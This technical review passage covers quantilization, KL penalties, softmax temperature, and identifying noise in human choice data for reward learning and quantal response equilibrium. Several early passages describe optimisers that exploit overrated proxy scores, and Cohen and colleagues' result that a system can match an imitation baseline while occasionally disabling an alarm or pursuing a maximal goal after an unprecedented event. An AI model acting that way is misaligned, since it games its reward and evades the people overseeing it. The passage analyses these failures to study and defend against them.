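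These results also give reason to doubt some common ways of combining imitation with a score. If a system adds a reward for resembling human behaviour to U and then maximises the total, it will usually choose a single action. When actions vary continuously, each action has a baseline probability of zero, so its hidden harm can be unlimited without affecting the baseline's average. A KL penalty avoids this particular failure because it applies to the whole distribution and is infinite for a rule that always takes one such action.

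In *When to use quantilization* (2019), a forum post, Carey suggests that an AI system with broad freedom to act could do enormous good or harm, which would favour pure imitation. For narrower tasks, quantilising might work if four conditions hold. Doing slightly better than a person must be enough. The designer must express everything important either in the score or through the demonstrations. The system must not make large unseen benefits rarer. The score must rise steeply enough near the top to justify leaving the baseline. Carey is unsure whether any important task meets all four conditions.

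### When bad options are numerous

A designer without data on human behaviour may default to a uniform baseline, which gives every option the same probability. Many systems that learn by trial and error use one implicitly, because their training objective includes a bonus for randomness, which has the same effect as a KL penalty relative to a uniform baseline.

Choosing evenly was safe in the example from Marklund and colleagues, where 900 of 1,000 policies led to the same ordinary outcome, but it is dangerous when most options are bad. Suppose one option in a million is good and scores 5 points higher than all the others. Softmax with λ = 1 then chooses it about 0.015% of the time. To choose it half the time, the designer must raise λ to about 2.8, but then a bad option that the proxy overrates by 10 points is more than a million times as likely to be chosen as the good one. A λ high enough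 to offset the number of bad options is therefore too high to protect against errors in the proxy.

When most of the options are overrated, no value of λ makes softmax work. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a good state with an observed reward just below 1, and all the other actions lead to a single corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. With 101 actions, softmax reaches the corrupt state at least 99% of the time at any λ. Their quantilising agent goes to each state half the time.

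This difference comes from what the agent randomises over, although they present it as evidence that quantilising is a better way to randomise. Their quantilising agent chooses between two states, whereas softmax chooses among 101 actions. A quantiliser that ranked the actions instead and took the top half would always end up in the corrupt state. Softmax over the two states would choose them almost equally often at a low λ. The baseline should therefore not give an outcome more weight merely because there are many ways to reach it.

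### Learned baselines

A language model trained on human text is a far better baseline than a uniform one, because it gives almost no probability to the vast number of nonsensical answers. But developers must choose which version of the model to use. *ARMOR* (2026) studied long training runs at the stage when further optimisation starts to do harm. Penalising distance from the original base model made performance deteriorate quickly, so the experiments used the best model found so far as the reference. Even then, a KL penalty did not keep training both stable and improving. One reason is that the penalty discourages answers the reference model rarely gives, but does not directly punish the loss of good answers it could give.

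Moving the baseline also weakens the guarantees. If a developer applies softmax with λ = 10, makes the result the new baseline, and applies softmax again with the same scores, the result is the same as applying it once to the original baseline with λ = 20. Similarly, two rounds of a 0.1-quantiliser are equivalent to one round with q = 0.01. The guarantees limit how far each round moves from the one before, but they don't limit the total distance from the original baseline as rounds are repeated.

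Even a fixed model of human behaviour is only an estimate of what people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system can stay close to such a model without staying close to the people. Suppose a person would never disable a certain alarm, but the model gives it a 1% chance because the training data contain no similar situation. A system that matches the model disables the alarm 1% of the time, and its KL divergence is zero from the model but infinite from the person. A 0.01-quantiliser could disable the alarm every time.

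Cohen and colleagues argue that a well-designed imitator will make errors of this kind. They analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the behaviour it has observed and gives more weight to shorter ones. For each explanation of how people behave, there is another in which they behave that way until some event E occurs and then start maximising U. The second is longer only by the description of E, U and a few further details. If E has never happened, both explanations fit the data equally well, so the imitator can't rule out the longer one.

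If the extra description takes D bits, the imitator gives the maximising behaviour at least 2^(−D) times the weight of the original explanation. Summing over all explanations shows that a system can pursue a near-maximal U after E with a total KL divergence from the imitator of only about D bits, however long the system runs. This total does not depend on how safely the people in the data behaved. D is small when the score U and the unprecedented event E are simple to describe.

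More data helps very little. The simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex as the record of human behaviour grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a system to earn a reward while staying close to Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that was nearly state of the art at the time. They found that the model tended not to rule out simple behaviours and that the trained system exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

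They do not blame KL divergence itself, since other measures, such as total variation distance, can be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two rules give to the same event. A system that copies a trusted person 99% of the time and does something disastrous the other 1% is within 0.01 of that person by this measure, even if the person would never do such a thing and the system's model of them is perfect.

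Cohen and colleagues propose changing the baseline. The imitator would ask for help whenever it was too uncertain about what a person would do, instead of spreading probability over everything the person might conceivably do. In theory, this avoids the problem because the system has no unfounded probabilities to amplify. However, an exact version requires too much computation to run, and they had no way to test an approximation.

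## What choice data can reveal about noise

Developers usually learn the score U from people's choices, but choices alone don't determine its scale. With λ set to 5, an AI may nearly always take the top option or only slightly favour it, depending on how noisily the developers assumed people chose. A designer therefore needs to know which parts of U come from the data and which come from that assumption.

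### The units of a learned score

Under the logit model, the log-odds that a person picks A over B equal β(u(A) − u(B)). If raters prefer A in 73% of comparisons, the log-odds are about 1. A utility gap of 1 with β = 1 fits this, and so does a gap of 0.5 with β = 2. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so more data of the same kind cannot separate β from the scale of the utilities.

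The table shows what happens when an AI system with an even baseline and λ = 5 uses the inferred gap.

| Assumed β | Inferred utility gap | Probability that the system picks A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 99.995% |
| 1 | 1 | 99.3% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 92.4% |

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that any claim about the right temperature is meaningless unless the scale of the rewards is fixed, and that tuning both λ and the reward scale is redundant.

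According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the standard approach treats β as a fixed number. If β is set to 1, U is in units of the log-odds of the raters' choices.

This convention is harmless for some purposes. Argmax ignores the scale of U, and a designer with separate measurements of V can find the best λ for the score as it stands, because the covariance test doesn't involve β. It causes trouble when β differs between parts of the data. Suppose careful raters with β = 2 compare medical answers, hurried raters with β = 0.5 compare recipes, and the true utility gap is 1 in both cases. A developer who assumes β = 1 throughout will learn gaps of 2 and 0.5, and will unintentionally make the system choose four times as sharply among medical answers as among recipes.

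Games have the same ambiguity. As *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) points out, a highly rational player with little at stake behaves just like an erratic player with a lot at stake.

One can separate utilities from β by defining the scale of utility. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) treats a rater's utility as a weighted average of several known scores, with weights that add up to 1. If the choices give coefficients of 3 for helpfulness and 2 for brevity, β is their sum, 5, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Estimating both coefficients requires comparisons in which helpfulness and brevity vary separately. β also depends on the convention. If the squares of the weights had to add up to 1 instead, the same choices would give a β of about 3.6.

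### Errors that fit anything

The logit model assumes a particular distribution of errors. Without an assumption of this kind, choice frequencies do not even show which of two options a person prefers on average. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, say that specialists know this result well but rarely state it.

In one example, a person chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a lottery that pays 20 with a probability of 1 in 20. The person's attitude to risk varies from day to day. An amount x has utility x^α, where α is equally likely to take any value from 0.4 to 1.4. The person takes the lottery only when α exceeds 1, which is 40% of the time. On those days the lottery's expected utility can be much higher than the payment's, while on other days it is lower by at most 0.83. Averaged over all days, it is higher by 0.05, so an analyst who assumed symmetric errors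 would wrongly conclude from the choices that the person prefers the payment.

Even this answer depends on the units. The formula makes a payment of 1 worth 1 unit of utility every day. If a payment of 20 is worth 1 unit every day instead, the certain payment is better on average by about 0.05, but the person's choices are the same.

*Stochastic Choice* (Dong and Liu, 2019) gives a more extreme example, in which models with risk-aversion parameters of 0.1 and 100 can fit the same choices if the analyst may choose a different error distribution for each.

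Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, extend this to games. If the errors on a player's actions each average zero and are independent, but can have different distributions, then any behaviour in a finite normal-form game (one in which the players choose simultaneously) matches some QRE, as long as every action has some chance of being played.

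The proof takes the observed frequencies as given. This fixes each player's expected payoffs, so suitable errors can be found for one player at a time. Suppose action 2 pays 1 more than action 1, but the player picks action 1 90% of the time. The error on action 2 can be zero, and the error on action 1 can be +1.5 with a probability of 90% and −13.5 with a probability of 10%, which averages zero. Action 1 then comes out 0.5 ahead exactly 90% of the time.

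Requiring both errors to have the same distribution doesn't prevent this if they can be correlated. For example, suppose the error on action 2 is uniform between −6 and 6, and the error on action 1 is that error plus 1.2, minus 12 if the sum exceeds 6. Both errors are then uniform over the same range, but 90% of the time the error on action 1 is larger by 1.2.

A good fit in one game is therefore no evidence for QRE if the analyst could choose the errors freely. If the payoffs were unknown, the analyst could learn nothing about them from the behaviour either. Haile and colleagues do not conclude that QRE is wrong. The usual version, with independent logit errors and one β, permits only a narrow set of outcomes in many games, so data can contradict it. In a symmetric game with two actions, however, the outcome is a single number, and adjusting β may be enough to match it.

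### Assumptions that data can contradict

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, restrict the players' responses instead of the errors. Every action must have a positive probability that changes smoothly with expected payoffs. Raising one action's expected payoff while the others stay the same must make that action more likely. A player must also choose better-paying actions more often than worse-paying ones, which rules out the player who picks the worse action 90% of the time.

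Another approach is to assume that the errors keep the same distribution from game to game. An analyst can still choose a distribution to fit the first game, but that choice then restricts the possible choice probabilities in the second. Suppose the expected payoffs of a player's three actions change by +3, +1 and −1 between the two games. Haile and colleagues prove that the probability of the first action cannot fall, and neither can the combined probability of the first two.

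Removing options gives a similar test. Suppose a person picks A 20% of the time from a full menu, 40% of the time without B, and 40% of the time without C. Removing B adds the 20% of the time when the person ranks B first and A second. Removing C adds a different 20%, when the person ranks C first and A second. With both removed, the person must pick A at least 60% of the time. In a game, the other players may react to the shorter menu, so Haile and colleagues propose this test only for certain kinds of game, such as those in which the opponents' payoffs do not depend on what the player does.

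Logit also predicts that the log-odds between two options stay the same when other options are added to the menu or removed, and Pitis suggests testing this. Pairwise comparisons, the usual data for reward models, provide a weaker check. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, logit predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Probit, which assumes normal errors, predicts 89%, so it would take a lot of data to tell the two apart.

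Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, developed a test that works for any error distribution, provided it stays the same across games. Let W(u) be the average utility, errors included, that a player gets by always taking the best option when the expected payoffs are u. If the payoffs change to u′, the player could go on responding to each set of errors as before, which would change the average by Σ (u′(j) − u(j)) P(j). Responding optimally is at least as good, so

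W(u′) ≥ W(u) + Σ (u′(j) − u(j)) P(j).

If we add these inequalities over a cycle of games that returns to the first one, every W appears once on each side and cancels. The remaining terms must therefore add up to zero or less, a condition called cyclic monotonicity. Melo and colleagues can check it from payoffs and choice frequencies without estimating β or W.

In the following example, one action pays 1 in each game and the others pay 0.

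| Game | Action that pays 1 | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | B | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 3 | C | 50% | 10% | 40% |

Going from game 1 to game 2, A loses 1 and B gains 1, so the sum is −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1. The other two steps also give 0.1, so the total is 0.3, which violates the condition. A fixed bias towards B could explain game 1, but not why the player prefers C in game 2 and A in game 3.

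Any two of these games on their own satisfy cyclic monotonicity. Melo and colleagues state that, with two games, their condition implies Haile and colleagues' condition on cumulative probabilities, but games 1 and 2 are a counterexample. B's payoff rises relative to both alternatives, yet the probability of choosing B falls from 50% to 40%. The two tests can therefore detect different violations, so it is worth running both.

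With only two actions, cyclic monotonicity means that a player chooses an action at least as often when its payoff advantage is larger. Melo and colleagues calculate expected payoffs from the money at stake, which assumes that players care only about average winnings. A violation of cyclic monotonicity could mean that this assumption is wrong or that the errors grow with the stakes.

### Mistakes that people make every time

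People also make systematic mistakes, which do not average out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone cannot separate these from preferences. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns that reward function into actions and contains all the person's biases. Even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation, at least three explanations fit:

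- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and plans perfectly.
- The person wants the opposite, and always picks the worst action.
- The person wants nothing in particular, and the planner produces these actions regardless.

For any reward function, some planner (a rule for turning rewards into choices) fits the observed choices. Suppose someone buys a lottery ticket every week. They may enjoy the suspense, or they may want money and misjudge the odds. An assistant should buy the ticket in the first case and explain the odds in the second. The logit model rules out the explanation that people tend to choose what they want least only by assuming that β is positive, because reversing the signs of β and every utility leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

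Preferring the simplest explanation may not lead to a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function produces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each of the three explanations in the list adds only a few lines to that description, so they are all close to the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation is longer because it must also specify which actions were mistakes. Reversing both the planner and the reward function of a sensible explanation also hardly changes its length.

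The argument is partly informal, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions.

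Reward models have a similar problem. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), the log-odds of a comparison equal the utility gap between the answers multiplied by the rater's attention, plus a default pull towards one of the answers. If the attention multiplier is 1, log-odds of 1 could come from a gap of 1 and no default, or from a gap of −1 and a default of 2. More comparisons would make the estimate of the log-odds more precise but wouldn't rule out either explanation.

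A model can therefore fit behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out for decisions with later consequences. Suppose a student spends most evenings revising for an exam instead of watching films. An analyst who ignores the future will infer that the student enjoys revising. That model fits every evening so far, but it predicts that the student would keep revising if the exam were cancelled. Some other predictions would still be correct, because every reward function that fits the data implies them.

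### Known payoffs and rating anchors

The right kind of extra information can separate utilities from noise. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that rewards cannot generally be identified robustly from demonstrations, and that a system that picks its own questions can better distinguish preferences from noise.

The most direct way to estimate β is to watch people choose between options of known utility. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves that one menu is enough if it contains two options with different utilities. Suppose raters compare a correct solution to an arithmetic problem, worth 1 point, with an incorrect one, worth 0, and pick the correct one 88% of the time. The log-odds are 2, so β is 2 per point. If the same raters prefer one essay to another 73% of the time, the log-odds are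 1, and dividing by β gives a utility gap of half a point.

This calibration assumes that β is the same for both tasks. If raters are better at checking sums than at judging essays, it overstates β for essays and makes the inferred gaps between essays too small. Paying people in money also requires assumptions, because the experimenter knows the amounts but not their utilities.

Ratings of single answers can also fix the scale. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) model the utility of each answer as normally distributed, with its own mean and standard deviation. Comparisons alone can't fully determine these values, because the predicted comparisons stay the same if you add a constant to every mean or multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number.

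Fang and colleagues add two anchors, which are thresholds such as "acceptable" and "good", and record how often each answer exceeds them. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the lower and upper thresholds, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard normal curve that correspond to the two frequencies. (A frequency of 84% corresponds to 1, and 50% to 0.) Then

standard deviation = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂),

mean = τ₁ + z₁ × standard deviation.

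The next table sets "acceptable" at 0 and "good" at 1.

| Answer | Rated at least acceptable | Rated good | Mean utility | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 69% | 31% | 0.5 | 1 |

Answers 1 and 2 have the same mean, but opinions about answer 1 vary twice as much. A single threshold would not be enough to show this, because the 84% for answer 1 would fit either a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 or a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2.

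The unit of utility is now the distance between "acceptable" and "good", so it is only as meaningful as those labels. In their experiments on existing datasets, Fang and colleagues generated the labels with other reward models or language-model judges. The method did better than the alternatives on four datasets in which raters often disagreed. But if the judge overrates the same answers as the proxy does, the anchors will not reveal the error.

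### Response times

People usually take longer to choose between options they value almost equally. Response times therefore provide information about the size of a utility gap beyond what the choice itself provides.

The drift-diffusion model, standard in psychology, describes a chooser who gathers noisy evidence until a running total reaches either +b, and they choose A, or −b, and they choose B. On average the total moves at a rate v, the utility difference between the options. According to *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), the model reduces to the logit model if one ignores response times. The log-odds of choosing A are 2bv, so 2b takes the place of β, and choices alone again determine only the product of b and v.

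The average time separates the two factors. If the chooser picks A with probability p, the final total averages b(2p − 1). It also averages v multiplied by the mean response time, so

mean response time = b(2p − 1)/v.

Suppose two people both pick A 73% of the time. One has b = 1 and v = 0.5, and takes 0.92 units of time on average. The other has b = 2 and v = 0.25, and takes 3.7 units. The second person cares half as much about the difference but waits for twice as much evidence, and so takes four times as long.

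This calculation assumes that everyone's evidence is equally noisy and that the recorded time consists only of deliberation. If someone reads slowly, the formula will make them look like a cautious chooser with a weak preference.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume only that larger momentary utility differences lead to faster choices. They prove that a person prefers x to y on average, or is at least indifferent, if choices of x outnumber choices of y within every time limit. Because larger differences produce faster choices, the choices made within a time limit are those where the difference exceeded some size. If x leads within every limit, differences above any given size therefore favour x at least as often as y. Adding up over all sizes shows that the average difference favours x or is zero.

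In the lottery example, the largest differences favour the lottery, so most of the fastest choices are for it. Once slower choices are also counted, the certain payment is chosen more often. Because neither option leads throughout, an analyst using this criterion would draw no conclusion and would avoid the mistake that the symmetry assumption causes.

If errors are symmetric, response times can also predict choices between options that nobody has compared. Suppose a person picks z over x 80% of the time and z over y 60% of the time. For each pair, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues take the response times for choices of z and find the percentile equal to the share of choices against z divided by the share for z. This is the 25th percentile (20/80) for x and about the 67th (40/60) for y. With symmetric errors, the momentary utility difference at each of these times is exactly twice the pair's average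 difference, so the pair with the longer time has the smaller average difference. If that pair is z and x, then x is closer to z in utility than y is, and the person prefers x to y. Comparing mean or median times instead would not be reliable.

### Pooled choices

A model that is accurate for one person can still mislead when the data come from many people. Suppose half of a group always prefers A and the other half always prefers B. The pooled data show a 50–50 split, so a logit model gives log-odds of zero, the same as for one indifferent person who chooses by tossing a coin. Asking each person the same question twice would distinguish the two cases.

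| Group | Choices of A | People who give the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses at random | 50% | 50% |
| Half choose A 88% of the time, half choose B 88% of the time | 50% | 79% |
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 50% | 100% |

A designer who mistakes the last group for the first may conclude that the choice hardly matters. Suppose everyone in the last group values their favourite answer at 1 and the other at 0. The average utility is then 0.5 if everyone gets the same answer or if answers are given at random, and 1 if each half gets its favourite.

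As Fang and colleagues point out, a standard reward model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. If people split 60–40 and each is certain of their choice, the gap is only 0.41. Pooling people's choices can also affect tests of quantal response equilibrium (QRE). Melo and colleagues reject QRE for their pooled data but not for many of their individual subjects.

Pooling can even reverse the ranking. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A by 1 unit of utility and 40% prefer B by 2 units. B's average utility is then 0.2 units higher than A's. If every rater follows the drift-diffusion model with b = 1, the first group picks A 88% of the time and the second 2% of the time, so A wins 54% of the comparisons. A model fitted to the choices will therefore rank A first.

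Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how to recover the mean utility difference from response times, even if each rater is anonymous and answers only once. In the example, the second group decides in 0.48 units of time on average and the first in 0.76. The paper's estimator weights each choice according to its response time, so that the weighted choices average out to that mean.

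Calculating the weights requires knowing b, the amount of evidence that raters need. Echenique and colleagues estimate it from the fastest responses, whose frequency depends much more on b than on the raters' preferences. They assume that all raters have the same b, which is equivalent to assuming that they have the same β. Standard datasets for training language models do not yet include response times, although recording them would take very little effort.

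### When noise depends on the situation

The same person's β may also change from one situation to another. *Complexity and Misspecification* (Fudenberg and Mudekereza, 2026) shows how this can happen when a person's preferences stay the same but they worry that their model of the world is wrong.

They start from a model in which paying attention is costly. The chooser decides how much to learn about the situation before acting, and the best policy turns out to be a logit rule whose β is 1 divided by the cost of information. Fudenberg and Mudekereza then suppose that the chooser guards against a pessimistic account of how likely each situation is. This account can depart from the chooser's usual beliefs, but at a penalty, and the chooser takes simple accounts, which concentrate on a few situations, more seriously than complicated ones. The logit rule survives, but β now varies:

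β in a situation = (1/cost of information) × (pessimistic probability of the situation / usual probability).

Suppose the information cost is 1, and the chooser usually puts the probability of a crisis at 10%, but at 40% in the pessimistic account. β is then 4 in a crisis and 0.67 in calm conditions. If two options differ in utility by 1 and the chooser picks them equally often overall, it picks the better one 98% of the time in a crisis and 66% of the time in calm conditions. If the probability of a crisis is instead 100% in the pessimistic account, β is 10 in a crisis and zero in calm conditions.

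A designer who distrusts U may make the system's choices noisier. These choosers also distrust their model, but they respond by choosing less noisily in the situations they fear and more noisily elsewhere.

Fudenberg and Mudekereza suggest that this explains why economists fitting logit models often have to let β vary between people and contexts. They do not test the explanation against data, and other causes, such as fatigue, could produce similar variation. Whatever the cause, an analyst who assumed a constant β in this example would infer that the utility gap was six times as large in a crisis as in calm conditions. Calibrating β on calm questions would not correct the error, because the same people choose with a different β in a crisis.

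## Measuring noise in people and in language models

If β can change with the situation, an estimate of it describes particular people facing particular payoffs. Most of the evidence on whether a β measured in one setting holds in another comes from students who played short games for money.

### Estimating β from repeated choices

The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Offer options with known payoffs and state the unit, such as points or cents, because choices alone do not fix the scale of utility.
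2. Have people choose from the same menus many times, preferably without telling them the results, so that they do not learn between choices.
3. Find the β that makes the observed choices most probable under the logit formula. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood.
4. Calculate how far chance could have moved the estimate.
5. Use the estimate to predict choices from menus that played no part in it.

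Suppose a person chooses 100 times between two options, one of which is better by 2 points, and picks the better one 75 times. The logit model gives the better option a probability of p = 1/(1 + exp(−2β)), so the log-likelihood of the 100 choices is

75 log p + 25 log(1 − p).

Its slope with respect to β is 2 × (75 − 100p), which is zero when p = 0.75. The odds are then 3 to 1, so 2β = ln 3 and β is about 0.55 per point.

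The curvature at the peak gives the uncertainty, because near a sharp peak, other values of β explain the choices much less well. The second derivative here is −4 × 100 × 0.75 × 0.25 = −75, and the standard error is 1/√75, or about 0.12. An approximate 95% interval for β runs from 0.32 to 0.78. This calculation treats the choices as independent, but a person who settles on an answer and keeps repeating it provides much less information than 100 independent choices would.

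How much a choice tells us about β also depends on the size of the gap between the options. Whatever their β, people choose almost at random when the options are nearly equal and almost never make a mistake when the gap is huge, so these choices provide little information. Under the logit model, a choice provides the most information about β when people choose the better option about 92% of the time. For this person, that means a gap of about 4.4 points, and 100 choices at that gap would give a standard error of 0.08 for β.

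Some results don't give a sensible finite estimate of β. If the person picks the better option all 100 times, the likelihood keeps rising with β, so the estimate is infinite. If they pick it fewer than 50 times, the best-fitting β is negative, and a program that doesn't allow negative values will report zero.

For the final step, β = 0.55 predicts that this person will choose the better of two options 4 points apart 90% of the time. If they again choose it only 75 times in 100, the β estimated from these new choices alone is 0.27. A difference this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so a single value of β per point probably does not describe this person's choices.

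### Estimating β in a game

In a game, the expected payoff of an action depends on what the other players do. One way to estimate β is to calculate the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) for each value of β and keep the value whose predicted frequencies best fit the observed ones. A quicker method calculates each action's expected payoff from the opponents' observed frequencies, then estimates β as if each player were choosing among options with fixed payoffs.

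*Doing statistical game theory* (Turocy, 2016) applies both methods to an experiment by Jack Ochs that McKelvey and Palfrey used in their original paper. Each player picks a first or a second action. Player 1 wins if the actions match and player 2 wins otherwise, but player 1's prize is four times as large when both pick the first action as when both pick the second. In the Nash equilibrium, player 1 picks each action half the time and player 2 picks the first action only 20% of the time. In a QRE, player 1 favours the first action because of the larger prize.

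The table gives β per US cent at 1982 prices. The equilibrium method reproduces McKelvey and Palfrey's own estimates.

| Periods | Player 1 picks first action | Player 2 picks first action | β, equilibrium method | β, payoff method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.85 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | infinite | 0 |

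For the last four periods, the equilibrium method indicates perfect play and the payoff method indicates completely random play. Given their opponents' play, both players would have earned more from the first action, but both chose it less than half the time. No positive β can produce this, so the payoff method returns zero. The equilibrium method is limited to outcomes that some QRE predicts, and the best fit among those is the Nash equilibrium, where β is infinite. Even this fits badly, since it predicts 50% and 20% instead of the observed 45.5% and 28.5%. The infinite estimate is therefore not evidence that the players had stopped making mistakes.

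To see how much the estimates vary by chance, Turocy simulated 100 pairs of players who followed a QRE with β = 1.5 for 50 plays each. The equilibrium method's estimates averaged 1.50, but they ranged from 0 to 5.2 with a standard deviation of 0.78. The payoff method averaged 1.35 and gave the lower estimate for 86 of the 100 pairs. In further simulations with a true β of 0.25, the equilibrium method averaged 0.47, because its estimates cannot fall below zero.

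Ochs's blocks were much larger than 50 plays, although their exact size is uncertain. Turocy assumes 2,048 plays in each 16-period block and cannot reproduce McKelvey and Palfrey's log-likelihood for the first block. He gets −2,796, while they report −1,747. Assuming 1,280 plays would remove almost all of the discrepancy without changing β, because β depends only on the frequencies. With 1,280 independent plays, the standard error near β = 1.5 would be roughly 0.15. Chance could then explain the fall in β from 1.85 to 1.57, but almost certainly not the rise to 3.31.

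So β probably rose with experience, at least until the last few periods. Westveld and Hoff (2010) also studied repeated play, using the centipede game, in which players take turns deciding whether to end the game or let the prize grow. They found that a QRE model fits students' choices better if it lets their errors change as they repeat the game. An estimate of β from beginners may therefore be too low for the same people once they have more experience.

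### How well the logit model fits

Maximum likelihood gives an estimate of β even if the model is wrong, so the model's fit must be tested separately. Melo and colleagues applied their test, which does not assume logit errors, to the choices of 96 students at the University of California, Irvine. The students played two or four games with three actions per player, for 10 or 20 rounds each, against randomly chosen opponents. The column player's payoffs were the same in every game, but the row player's varied.

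The test rejected QRE for the pooled data, with a statistic of 68.2 against a 5% critical value of 30.0. All the evidence against QRE came from the row players. When Melo and colleagues tested each student separately, they rejected QRE for 29 of the 96. Allowing for risk aversion made little difference to either result.

The individual results are weaker support for QRE than they may seem, because each student made few choices and the test rejects too rarely. In 500 simulated datasets of 1,000 choices that did follow QRE, the test rejected QRE 9 times, when a 5% test should do so about 25 times. With only a few dozen choices per student, it may also miss moderate violations.

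Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie collected more choices from each person in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2024), a Bank of Canada working paper. At the University of Vienna, 100 students each played 200 games of matching pennies. One prize for each player varied from game to game, between 10 and 48, while the others stayed at 8 or 16. The researchers then tested whether each student responded to the opponents' actual behaviour as a quantal response model requires, and the result depended heavily on what else the researchers assumed.

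| Assumptions | Students for whom the test rejects quantal response |
|---|---|
| Utility equals money, and errors are logistic | 70% |
| Only one of these | About 50% |
| Neither | 30% |

A more flexible model is harder to reject partly because it can fit more patterns, including accidental ones. Hoelzemann and colleagues therefore also estimated the models on half the students and predicted the choices of the other half. The models that did not assume a particular shape for the errors predicted best. Once that assumption was dropped, allowing utility to differ from the amount of money mattered much less. The students showed clear risk aversion only for prizes above about €40.

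Simulations in the same paper show that a wrong assumption about errors can lead a test to reject QRE falsely. The simulated players followed QRE exactly, but their errors were asymmetric. With 2,000 choices in each role, a test that assumed logistic errors rejected QRE every time. A test can therefore reject logit QRE because errors aren't logistic, even if people do choose better options more often.

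Assuming that people are alike also makes a test more likely to reject QRE. When Hoelzemann and colleagues pooled the students and assumed they all had the same utility function, the test rejected QRE even with a flexible error distribution. The model still captured more than 90% of the achievable improvement over random guessing. With thousands of choices, a test can detect departures too small to matter for most predictions.

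Small and very large estimated errors were more common than in a logistic distribution, and moderate ones were rarer. The errors also did not average zero. Students overvalued whichever action appeared at the top of the screen by about €3, or 6% of the largest prize. In a logit model with no term for position, this bias shows up as a difference in utility or as extra noise. Anyone who collects comparisons for a reward model can avoid that by randomising the order of the answers.

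### Noisy choices and noisy beliefs

A player may choose inconsistently because their expectations about the opponent keep changing. The standard estimate of β attributes all of this variation to noise in the choice itself. Friedman and Ward (2019) separated the two sources in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* by asking players what they expected.

Their games resembled Ochs's. One of player 1's prizes ranged from 1 to 80 across six versions, while every other prize stayed at 20. Of 164 students at Columbia University and Barnard College, 110 stated beliefs as well as choosing actions. They saw each game five times, mixed in with others, and each time estimated the probability that a student in the other role had chosen a particular action. The students in that other role had already chosen, and nobody received feedback, so new information could not explain changes in the estimates.

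Students' stated beliefs still varied a lot. The gap between a student's highest and lowest answers for the same game averaged 25 percentage points in player 1's role and 21 in player 2's. Careless reporting cannot explain all of this variation, because the students' actions tended to change along with their stated beliefs.

Friedman and Ward then predicted how often each student would choose each action, using one source of noise at a time. In one calculation, the student held a fixed belief and chose noisily. In the other, beliefs varied as reported and the student always took the best action given their current belief.

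| Source of noise in the prediction | Average error, player 1 | Average error, player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 11 points | 13 points |
| Beliefs only | 11 points | 16 points |
| Completely random choice | 36 points | 41 points |

Player 2's higher error in the second row comes largely from four students who nearly always chose the action that was worse given their stated beliefs. Without these students, the beliefs-only prediction does slightly better than the choices-only one. Asking about beliefs also changed how people played as player 1.

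If an estimate of β ignores noise in beliefs, it will be too low for decisions in which beliefs do not matter. Friedman and Ward show this with invented data. In one game, a player's two actions have expected payoffs of 32 and 12, and the player takes the better one 60% of the time, which gives a β of only 0.02 per point. If the same player could choose between a certain 32 and a certain 12, that β would again predict 60%. But the player might well take the 32 in 95% of choices, because they would no longer have to guess what someone else would do.

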